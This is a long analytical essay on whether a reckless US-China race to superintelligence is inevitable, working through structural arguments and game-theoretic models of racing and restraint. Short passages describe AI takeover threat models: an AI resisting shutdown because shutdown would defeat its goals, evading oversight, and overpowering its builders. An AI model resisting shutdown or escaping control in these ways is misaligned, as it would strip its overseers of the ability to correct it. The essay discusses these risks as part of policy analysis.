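# Is a Reckless US-China Race to Superintelligence Inevitable? Structure, Choice and Leaders Under Stress

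## What it means to call a reckless race inevitable

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence, and many people believe they are bound to race each other to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every strategically important field. People who hold this view usually also claim that both countries will cut back on safety, because whichever one stops to be careful will lose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes this as a narrative that has taken hold in the United States and quotes President Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

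The idea in its present form is fairly new. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, dates its rise to 2024. That year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, each published an essay urging democracies to stay ahead. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, then recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans.

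Both "race" and "inevitable" have several meanings, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

### The basic terms

A chess program beats every human at chess and can do nothing else. A superintelligence would have that sort of margin in weapons design, hacking, persuasion and scientific research at once. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. (The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, which is a different usage.)

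A government might want to reach superintelligence first to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in 2014 for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". For instance, an AI that could find all of a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers might leave that rival without a working nuclear deterrent. Ordinary superiority falls well short of this. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents and still, in his judgement, failed to get its way.

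Loss of control means that advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions and nobody can correct it any longer. This can happen without malice, which Rendall and colleagues illustrate with Stephen Hawking's example of people who build a hydroelectric dam and drown the ants in the valley, though they do not hate ants. The makers could not count on switching the system off, because it would have a reason to prevent a shutdown, which would defeat almost any goal it had. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report describes such scenarios as possible if AI systems become able to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans.

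A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) gives the example of an army that hands more battlefield decisions to machines because they are faster. Its rival, afraid of being too slow, does the same. Neither gains an advantage, and both now have less control over the fighting. Scharre also cites a caution from the political scientist Charles Glaser that making a rival less secure does harm only through how the rival reacts, and may even deter it from attacking.

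### Four kinds of competition

Much of what people call the AI race is companies competing for customers. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* names revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of success in that race. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Both companies are American. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the contest to build AGI is mostly between companies with headquarters in the United States. Competition is recognizably commercial when firms change course in response to money or customers, whatever a foreign government is doing, and the losing firm loses sales.

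In a technology race, several parties want to reach the same milestone first, and each speeds up because it believes the others are trying to reach it too. The standard example is the race to the Moon. You can recognise a race by checking whether one side moves its timetable forward when it learns of the other's progress.

People disagree about whether AI has such a milestone. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that it has none, and that a leader's advances tend to help its competitors advance too. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but the release showed everyone else that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay written before GPT-5, makes the same point with historical examples. Electricity, cars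 and computers made some people rich, and today every developed country has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. The essay argues that AI would resemble nuclear weapons only if it crossed a threshold after which it improved itself extremely quickly.

Even the atomic bomb is an ambiguous precedent. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, observes that coming first mattered a great deal in the Second World War, but that it is less clear that coming second or third mattered much in the Cold War. How much coming first in AI matters therefore depends partly on whether AI can give a decisive advantage and partly on whether the US and China are in a struggle for survival.

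These are good arguments that a race would be a mistake, but weaker arguments that no race exists. Whether governments race depends on what they believe, so two of them can exhaust themselves pursuing a goal that does not exist.

"Arms race" has a narrower meaning than its everyday use suggests. Scharre uses political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more comparable powers increase military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year and arms-race growth above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 25. The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a classic case. Military AI did not come close when Scharre wrote. One estimate put US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per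 cent of the defence budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition". But a small share doesn't rule out an arms race, because Wallace's test concerns growth and most AI investment is private, so it falls outside any defence budget. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) still leaves open whether the present competition is an arms race or ordinary modernisation. The label matters because, as the same paper notes, arms races between existing rivals are associated with a markedly higher probability of war.

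A reckless race is one in which the parties accept dangers they would refuse if they had no rival. Companies can run one, and so can governments with flat military budgets. In a strategy memorandum of the US Department of War (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth accepted a danger and gave the race as his reason. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He asked for the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and created a board with power to waive requirements that are not in statute. However, he did not define "alignment", he was writing about military use of AI in general rather than superintelligence, and the memorandum is evidence about only one side.

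That stated reason matters because carelessness alone does not show that a race is reckless in this sense. Scharre recounts how the programme developing the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, carried out 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the rush to meet a funding deadline. To identify a reckless race, an observer has to see safety standards loosen when the rival gains or takes risks and tighten when the rival slows down.

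In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) looked for something like this in the laboratory. They paired participants in a game of at least five rounds. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback on winning or tying, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful under the 90 per cent ceiling than under the 60 per cent one, and that a player's general taste for risk would show in their choices, but neither prediction held. In an exploratory analysis of data from 338 participants, they found that people chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so and when they had fallen behind.

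This is the pattern that marks a reckless race, but the evidence for it is modest. The researchers looked for it after their main hypotheses had failed. Every participant had an opponent, so nobody knows how the same people would have played alone. The setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a loss of control over superintelligence would also affect countries that hadn't caused it.

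### Three senses of "inevitable"

Someone who calls the race inevitable may mean that the situation forces it. According to this structural claim, two powerful rivals with no authority above them would race for a prize that neither could risk losing, whoever led the two countries and whatever those leaders believed.

Some people who call a reckless race inevitable may mean only that it is very likely. A forecaster can put the chance at 90 per cent and still think that nothing compels it. The forecast might rest on lobbying, the habits of the two bureaucracies and the people now in office, which all happen to make a race more likely.

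A race can also come about because people expect it. Arbel and Tokson call this a "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. American officials declare a race and fund it, Chinese officials read the spending as a threat and speed up, and the Americans cite the Chinese response as proof that they were right. Mateusz thought the Commission's Manhattan Project proposal could work this way. Some people who spread the belief also had other motives. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls that Mark Zuckerberg, facing senators in 2018 after a privacy scandal, warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors.

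Evidence against one of these claims does not necessarily weaken the others. If China is not racing to superintelligence today, as Rendall and colleagues think, that would weaken the structural claim, because the rivalry that is supposed to cause the race already exists. A defender can answer that the pressure begins only once superintelligence looks close. The same evidence would weaken a forecast about the next ten years much less, and it would not weaken the self-fulfilling version at all. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that Beijing may feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold.

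Suppose historians found a rivalry with exactly the same structure in which the leaders held back. That one case would refute the claim that situations like this always force a race, but it would barely change the forecaster's estimate of 90 per cent, which already allows for one exception in ten.

The structural and self-fulfilling accounts contradict each other, but the race looks the same from outside under either one, with two governments accelerating and each citing the other as the reason. The accounts differ on whether changing the leaders' minds could stop the race. That would achieve nothing if the situation forces the race, but it could be enough if belief drives it, provided that both sides changed their minds and each knew the other had.

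A good deal of policy depends on this. Mateusz divides the American case for racing into four claims: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage first, that the country can get it soon enough to make the effort worthwhile, and that trying is the best bet even if rivals react. Advocates often answer the worry about rivals by saying that China would race anyway. This could mean that the situation forces China to race, in which case American restraint would achieve nothing, or that China would race because it expects America to, in which case restraint might prevent the race.

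### How the level of abstraction matters

A reckless race may seem inevitable partly because people describe it abstractly, as two rivals competing for one prize. But a theory of markets also predicts that a shopkeeper will charge the going price, and some shopkeepers charge less because they like their customers. People who know the theory can even want to correct them, as if shopkeepers ought to charge the equilibrium price. People make the same mistake in AI policy when they treat a prediction that countries will race as advice to race properly.

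*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* applies this to the supposed trade-off between safety and speed. It concludes that, when examined concretely, safety measures have an effect on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain", meaning they might slow America down slightly or might help it. The trade-off looks huge in general terms because the more powerful one expects AI to be, the more it matters who gets it first.

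If a reckless race looks unavoidable only in a model without companies, budgets or particular leaders, it may look that way because of what the modeller left out. An argument of this kind can discredit the model as evidence that the race is inevitable, but it cannot show that the race is avoidable. Abstract reasoning is often right. We can predict that a casino will win in the end without knowing anything about a particular gambler, and most shopkeepers do charge the going price. Detail can also make matters worse, as the funding deadline did for the Osprey.

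The shopkeeper analogy fits Washington and Beijing poorly in one respect. In a market with thousands of shops, one generous owner hardly moves the average, but with only two governments, one leader's peculiarities can change the outcome for better or worse. Still, a careful leader cannot secure restraint alone, because a careless one can end it. Rendall and colleagues invoke the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the least cautious actor to decide the outcome when any one of several can go ahead alone.

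### Leaders under stress

If individual leaders matter this much, so does their state of mind when the danger feels close. People experience acute stress when the stakes are high, time is short and they doubt they can cope, and a crisis over advanced AI could easily bring it on. Rendall and colleagues expect the risk of miscalculation to be especially high when policymakers have to handle floods of AI-generated data under time pressure. A leader under such stress may escalate by threatening the rival or by dropping safeguards to catch up. But leaders may also fear the technology itself, a danger the rival shares, since no state gains if another loses control of a superintelligence. Leaders who come to see things this way regard the rival as equally unable to stop safely alone, and therefore as a possible partner. Psychology and the history of crises offer some evidence on when leaders react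 in each way.

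## The argument that the situation forces a race

If the situation itself forces a race, it should be possible to predict one from a few facts about the positions of the United States and China, without knowing who governs them. Different writers supply different parts of this argument. At its strongest it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. No authority stands above states, so neither country can count on anyone to protect it from the other or to enforce a promise between them.
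2. The first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Neither country can verify that the other is holding back.
4. Each country judges losing to the other to be as bad as a catastrophe caused by AI, or worse.
5. Therefore each country races, even when it knows that haste makes a catastrophe more likely.

Part of the argument's appeal is that it does not require either side to be aggressive or stupid. Two governments that wanted only to survive would still end up racing, provided both understood what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a government unaware of that potential would have no motive to race.

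### No authority above states

The claim about authority comes from realism, a school of thought in international relations. Slenzok explains in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* that Kenneth Waltz, realism's best-known modern theorist, wanted a theory of international politics to work like a theory of markets, which can predict outcomes without accounting for what happens inside firms. He replaced the market with anarchy, meaning that no government has authority over states.

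In his theory of "offensive realism", John Mearsheimer adds that states care most about survival and can never be certain of each other's intentions. He concludes that the strongest state is the safest, so great powers take whatever chances they get to pull ahead. Tinnirello applies this theory to AGI and superintelligence in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*. He thinks it very likely that AI will become a tool of war. He also discusses proposals such as Nick Bostrom's "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. An offensive realist would expect states to ignore such a principle unless somebody could enforce it.

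Anarchy, the absence of a world government, makes a race possible, but it does not force every pair of states into one. No authority stands above the United States and Canada, yet they are not racing to dominate each other. Waltz's theory also deliberately leaves out what happens inside states, so it cannot show that leaders and institutions make no difference. Slenzok counts treating each state as a single actor among the flaws of the whole school.

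Anarchy also explains only part of the present competition. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper for the Hoover Institution, describes two "barely controlled" races, one among about five companies and the other between the two superpowers. He lists mostly financial and physical limits, such as the supply of chips, electricity and elite engineers, and investors' ability to provide up to $9 trillion over five years. He also includes public opposition to data centres but does not list regulation as a limit in the United States.

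Yet the American companies do have an authority above them, and it has chosen to do little. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order that would have set up a voluntary review of new AI models, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. The weaker version he signed on 2 June asks some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. Ferguson cites a Politico report that the delay came from the opposition of David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI "czar". A structural theorist could still say that the rivalry with China forced the choice, but Waltz's theory leaves out the influence of individual advisers. Ferguson argues for a détente based on AI arms control, which he thinks would also ease the pressure on the companies.

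### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He cites the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died.

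Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive. He expects it to overcome even nuclear deterrence, for example with mouse-sized drones that sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces, or robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. If AI improved itself fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough. The Gulf War isn't evidence that a lead can overcome nuclear deterrence, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The case for a decisive advantage over China therefore depends on forecasts about drones, sensors and missile defence that have no precedent.

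He did not think America's lead was secure. In the previous decade China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States had in total, so it might be able to build larger data centres. He also thought Chinese spies could easily steal the key algorithms or finished models from American laboratories.

His most distinctive claim is that racing can make the world safer. He expects the period in which AI rapidly improves itself to be dangerous, and thinks it might require a six-month delay or the use of a large share of computing power for research on keeping AI under control. A country two years ahead could do this by "cashing in" part of its lead, but a country two months ahead would hurry on for fear of being overtaken. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence,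 in return for China accepting rules on safety and the spread of the technology.

Dario Amodei has a similar worry. He told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that he saw no conflict between supporting limits on chip exports to China and fearing a race, because he was worried about a race in which the two countries were equally matched.

A lead does give a country time, but it is difficult to get. If America speeds up and China responds by speeding up too, America may spend a great deal and be no further ahead. Aschenbrenner himself expects China to make an extraordinary effort once its leaders "wake up" to AGI, and a huge American programme would probably alert them. A government also has to know how large its lead is before it can safely use any of it, which would be hard if the other side might already have stolen its models.

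Ordinary safety rules need not use up much of a lead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a further round of rules, with outside audits and checks on where chips are, might add another 1 per cent or so to the burden. But this estimate does not address Aschenbrenner's worry about a six-month delay at the critical moment.

The structural argument itself points to a flaw in the proposed deal. China would have to rely on a promise of non-interference from the United States, which could by then do as it liked, with no authority to hold it to its word. Chinese leaders who foresaw this would have good reason to act before the United States had won. They might race harder or, in the worst case, attack. Katzke and Futerman stress the danger of an attack, and TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* proposes to turn that danger into a policy of deterrence.

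Katzke and Futerman mainly reply by accepting the premise of a decisive advantage and examining what it implies. If AI improved gradually, rivals could keep up, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability. But a sudden leap is also when people are most likely to lose control, and an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states, which weakens the case for racing to protect democracy.

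Mateusz instead doubts that the advantage would be decisive, citing the inhabitants of North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal, who have only stone-age technology but have so far driven away everyone who tried to establish contact. The comparison is weak because industrial countries want almost nothing from the island, and Mateusz concedes that motives and culture matter as well as technology. A better argument is that an AI might be able to wreck civilisation without giving either country reliable control over the other, in which case a race would be just as dangerous but would not give the winner a decisive advantage.

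### Whether each side can verify the other's restraint

Even if two governments wanted to stop, each would need to know that the other had stopped. Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement would be unstable because "breakout", a sudden dash by one party, would be too easy and too rewarding. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, when each side kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building some more would still have faced destruction. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would be much more fragile, because a few secret bombs would give an enormous advantage. He argues that if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, an agreement on superintelligence would be fragile in the same way.

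Inspection carries its own security risk. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the country being watched. This is hardest when inspectors can hardly tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and when the technology is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI in general has both features, and Katzke and Futerman accept that controlling all of it is unlikely to work.

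Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a ban limited to superintelligence. With present methods, such a project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see without any inspector entering the country. Governments could also keep those data centres separate from the ones that run military AI. Aschenbrenner's own forecasts support their case, since he expects the largest computing clusters to need 100 gigawatts of power, and nobody could hide a site like that. However, a country might be able to cheat without building anything new, by secretly using permitted data centres for forbidden work. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use much less computing power.

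The US and China could probably verify some of each other's restraint now, so the claim that neither can is too strong. They may be able to verify less later, as AI methods improve and a short dash becomes enough to reach superintelligence.

### Losing as the worst outcome, and the "suicide region"

A government might still hold back if it feared the technology more than its rival, but Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why it might not. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it refrains, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will develop superintelligence and either lose control of it or dominate the world. If the American government regards these outcomes as equally bad, it will go ahead, because that carries the lower risk.

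The result depends heavily on how the government ranks the outcomes. If the same government thought Chinese dominance only half as bad as extinction, and expected China to keep control of its AI, the two options would be equally bad. People do not always rank defeat as the worst outcome. During the Second World War, when the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

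The Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026) takes the opposite view of how states will rank catastrophe and defeat. It argues that Washington and Beijing are caught in a "suicide region", in which both know that the technology is unsafe but are even more afraid of the other side getting it first. On this view, they would rather accept a high chance of catastrophe than certain defeat and the loss of their sovereignty.

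*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models the suicide region mathematically. In the model, two countries close to having AGI must each decide whether to deploy it. The first to deploy gets the whole prize if the AI turns out to be safe, but both countries suffer equally if it is unsafe.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that deployment costs 10, the AI has an even chance of being safe, and a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for each country. The country that goes first expects half the value of the prize, minus 50 for the danger and 10 for the cost. The other country wins nothing but faces the same danger, so it expects minus 50. Because the danger is the same for both, going first is better whenever half the prize is worth more than 10, and each country will deploy once the prize is worth more than 20. But the first country comes out ahead overall only if the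 prize is worth more than 120. Between 20 and 120, the suicide region, both are ready to deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If a disaster meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the region would stretch from 20 to 1,020, so a greater danger does not deter either country.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. He also finds that conscientious leaders can make matters worse. If a country believes that its own AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 per cent, it has an extra reason to go first, which grows stronger as the potential disaster gets larger. With the original numbers, that country would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

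The model's weak point is that Tan compares going first only with watching the rival go first, which makes the danger cancel out. He leaves out the possibility that neither country deploys, because he assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will continue. He explains why a country might run a terrible risk if it is sure that its rival is about to, but not why it should be sure. If holding back meant that nobody deployed, a country that waited would expect 0 instead of minus 50. The danger would then count in full, and the country would deploy only if the prize were worth more than 120.

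In Tan's equations, the loser only goes without the prize, so his result holds even if defeat is less bad than catastrophe. But it depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the two countries share the prize equally, neither has any reason to go first and the suicide region disappears.

### How racing teams give up safety

In Tan's model, countries can only deploy or wait, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets competitors choose how careful to be. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum called µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.

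The winner's safety level is then the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster for everybody. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because they did not build the AI.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, which is how Washington and Beijing rank the outcomes in the structural argument. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

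Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, and suppose first that neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both start out completely safe and one gives up 0.02 of its safety, it becomes 0.01 more likely to win, which raises its expected payoff by 0.01. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 0.02 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01. The team gains nothing by cutting corners, so both teams stay completely safe and there is no disaster.

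If each team instead knows its own capability but not the other's, each sets its safety at half its capability in equilibrium, because weaker teams have more reason to gamble. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3, and the chance of disaster is one in three.

If both teams know everything, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, up to the maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because its rival could then catch up only by dropping all precautions, which would make disaster certain. Leads are usually small, so the average chance of disaster rises to 42 per cent.

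The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer because there is less to lose if the rival wins. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each wins only one time in five. Its own carelessness therefore seldom causes a disaster, while a small cut in safety improves its chances as much as it would in a two-team race. Extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At a µ of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 4.7 per cent with two teams and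 4.0 per cent with five, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak enough to take risks with safety.

The effect of knowledge surprised the researchers. In 2013 they thought real AI developers were close to the case in which nobody knows anything, because nobody could tell how hard AI was or which approach would work. If they were right, the danger grows as the route to AI becomes clearer. However, the model covers only knowledge of capabilities, not verification that a rival has kept a promise, because its teams cannot make promises.

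This model partly supports Aschenbrenner. When everyone knows everything, a larger lead increases the leader's safety. But the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, so halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. The model can't be used to judge whether a race has to happen, because it assumes that every team takes part and that one of them always builds the AI.

### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

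In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the choice of whether to race. Two countries each decide once, at the same time, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one will get there first. Their chances are equal if they choose the same pace; otherwise, the faster one has the better chance. Both see the same benefits and dangers. If either accelerates, both suffer the same harm, which represents dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction or war.

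Suppose, for illustration, that coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20. A country that accelerates alone has a 75 per cent chance of winning, and otherwise the chances are even. If either or both accelerate, each country loses 10. If both keep to the baseline, each expects 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 70 and leaves its rival with 30. If both accelerate, each expects 50. Each country therefore does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, yet both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it forces a race provided that the countries choose once and care only about these payoffs.

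If the shared cost rises to 30, accelerating alone brings only 50, less than the 60 that each country gets from mutual restraint, so neither wants to move first. But if its rival accelerates, a country gets 30 by following and 10 by holding back. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. It is the trust dilemma, which *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats as the better description once the danger of AI is large enough.

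The result changes when the shared cost equals what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. In the example that gain is 20, the extra 25 per cent chance of winning multiplied by the difference of 80 between coming first and second. The report's title therefore describes only one of its two results.

Abraham and colleagues then model the countries as choosing repeatedly until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to maintain if AGI seems distant and the baseline pace brings better returns in the meantime, for instance from ordinary uses of AI. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. As AGI approaches, the final prize matters more relative to the returns along the way. Threats work only if each side can detect cheating, so the researchers conclude that countries will keep accelerating until they can share information and check each other's commitments.

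The researchers list many simplifications. For example, real governments disagree about the dangers, and a country that comes second may be able to copy the winner cheaply. One assumption especially important to the structural argument is that the full shared danger arises as soon as one country accelerates, so a country whose rival is already racing adds no danger by joining in. Tan's result depends on the same cancellation. If two careless projects are more dangerous than one, as seems likely, a country would have some reason to stay careful even when its rival is racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a later RAND paper, allows the dangers to accumulate and finds that this could create conditions for cooperation.

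### The premises that carry the conclusion

The argument depends much more on the premise of a decisive advantage than on the absence of a world government, which is equally true of countries that do not race. In RAND's model, if coming second were nearly as good as coming first, even a small shared danger would make restraint a stable choice. In Tan's model, the suicide region disappears when the rivals share the prize.

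Whether a country races when its rival might hold back depends on how it ranks defeat against catastrophe. If defeat is bad enough and the danger small enough, the country races anyway. If the danger is greater, it races only if it expects its rival to race. The premise about verification matters because a government that cannot check on its rival may assume that the rival is racing.

The structural claim therefore depends mostly on the size of the prize and on how confident each side is that the other will not stop. That confidence can change while everything else stays the same. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States goes ahead because it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if America refrains. If an agreement lowered that chance to 5 per cent, the United States would do better to wait, even with the same fear of defeat and the same 10 per cent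 risk of losing control.

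## How the danger of AI itself changes the incentives

In RAND's model, a large enough shared danger turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. An even larger danger can make restraint the better choice even if the rival races. The game the United States and China face therefore depends partly on how likely a race is to end in catastrophe.

### The same two countries in three games

Suppose two countries each choose once, at the same time, between racing and restraint. The numbers here are illustrative. Winning is worth 1, losing 0, and a catastrophe −3 to each country. If both hold back, each gets 0.6. A country that races alone wins unless it causes a catastrophe. If both race and avoid a catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning.

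In the first case, the danger is fairly small: a lone racer causes a catastrophe 5 per cent of the time and two racers 10 per cent of the time. A country that races alone expects 0.95 − (0.05 × 3) = 0.8. Its rival, which held back, gets 0 if all goes well and −3 if it doesn't, so it expects −0.15. If both race, there is a 90 per cent chance that they avoid catastrophe and get 0.5 each on average, and a 10 per cent chance that each gets −3. Each therefore expects 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.15.

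Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (0.8 instead of 0.6) or races (0.15 instead of −0.15). In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries therefore race and get 0.15 each, although they would each get 0.6 if both held back.

The game becomes a trust dilemma if a lone racer causes a catastrophe 20 per cent of the time and two racers cause one 30 per cent of the time. Racing alone then yields 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, holding back alone yields −0.6, and a mutual race yields 0.35 − 0.9 = −0.55. If the rival holds back, holding back is now better than racing (0.6 against 0.2). If the rival races, racing is still slightly better (−0.55 against −0.6), because the country faces most of the danger anyway and racing gives it a chance of winning.

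Here, a country can do better by holding back even if it thinks its rival will probably race. It gains 0.4 by holding back if the rival does the same, and loses 0.05 if the rival races. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when 0.4*q* is greater than 0.05(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 0.05/0.45, about 11 per cent.

Finally, suppose that two racers cause a catastrophe 40 per cent of the time, while the danger from one stays at 20 per cent. The payoff from a mutual race is now 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9, worse than the −0.6 from holding back alone. Restraint is now the best choice whether or not the rival races.

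| Chance of catastrophe (one racer / two) | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.15 | 0.15 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% / 30% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.55 | Trust dilemma |
| 20% / 40% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 | Restraint always best |

### Where the boundaries lie

In this example, racing against a restrained rival stops being worthwhile once it carries more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives a general rule for this boundary, which depends on the ratio of the loss from a catastrophe to the gain from winning, both measured against mutual restraint. Here the loss is 3.6 and the gain is 0.4, so the ratio is 9 and the boundary is 1 in 10. At a ratio of 99, the boundary would be 1 in 100.

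How bad losing is does not affect this boundary, because a country choosing between mutual restraint and racing alone cannot lose the race either way. Fear of defeat is therefore not enough to create a prisoner's dilemma, but it can greatly increase the trust that restraint requires. Suppose losing is as bad as a catastrophe, as the structural argument claims, and so worth −3. With dangers of 20 and 30 per cent, holding back alone now brings −3 for certain, while a mutual race brings −1.6. A country that holds back risks 1.4 to gain 0.4, so it needs to be at least 78 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too. Two governments that see defeat this way could easily end up racing, even though both would rather not.

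The other boundary, beyond which a country should hold back even if its rival races, depends on how much danger a second racer adds. If the only question is whether anybody can control superintelligence, two racers might be no more dangerous than one. If the danger is 20 per cent with either one racer or two, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. If the rival races, racing is still the better choice, because the danger is the same either way and cancels out, as in Tan's model. But if each project has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, two projects have a 36 per cent chance, which is enough to make holding back the best choice whatever the rival does.

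In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) gets a similar result from a simpler game. Two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better AI, which builds a better one in turn. A party that starts the process gains a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage of *r* to both parties. If the damage from two processes adds up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is 0.75, neither party should start when *r* is 1.5, and no value of *r* produces a trust dilemma. If a second process adds no damage, an *r* of 1.5 produces a trust dilemma. Conitzer thinks the real situation is probably somewhere in between.

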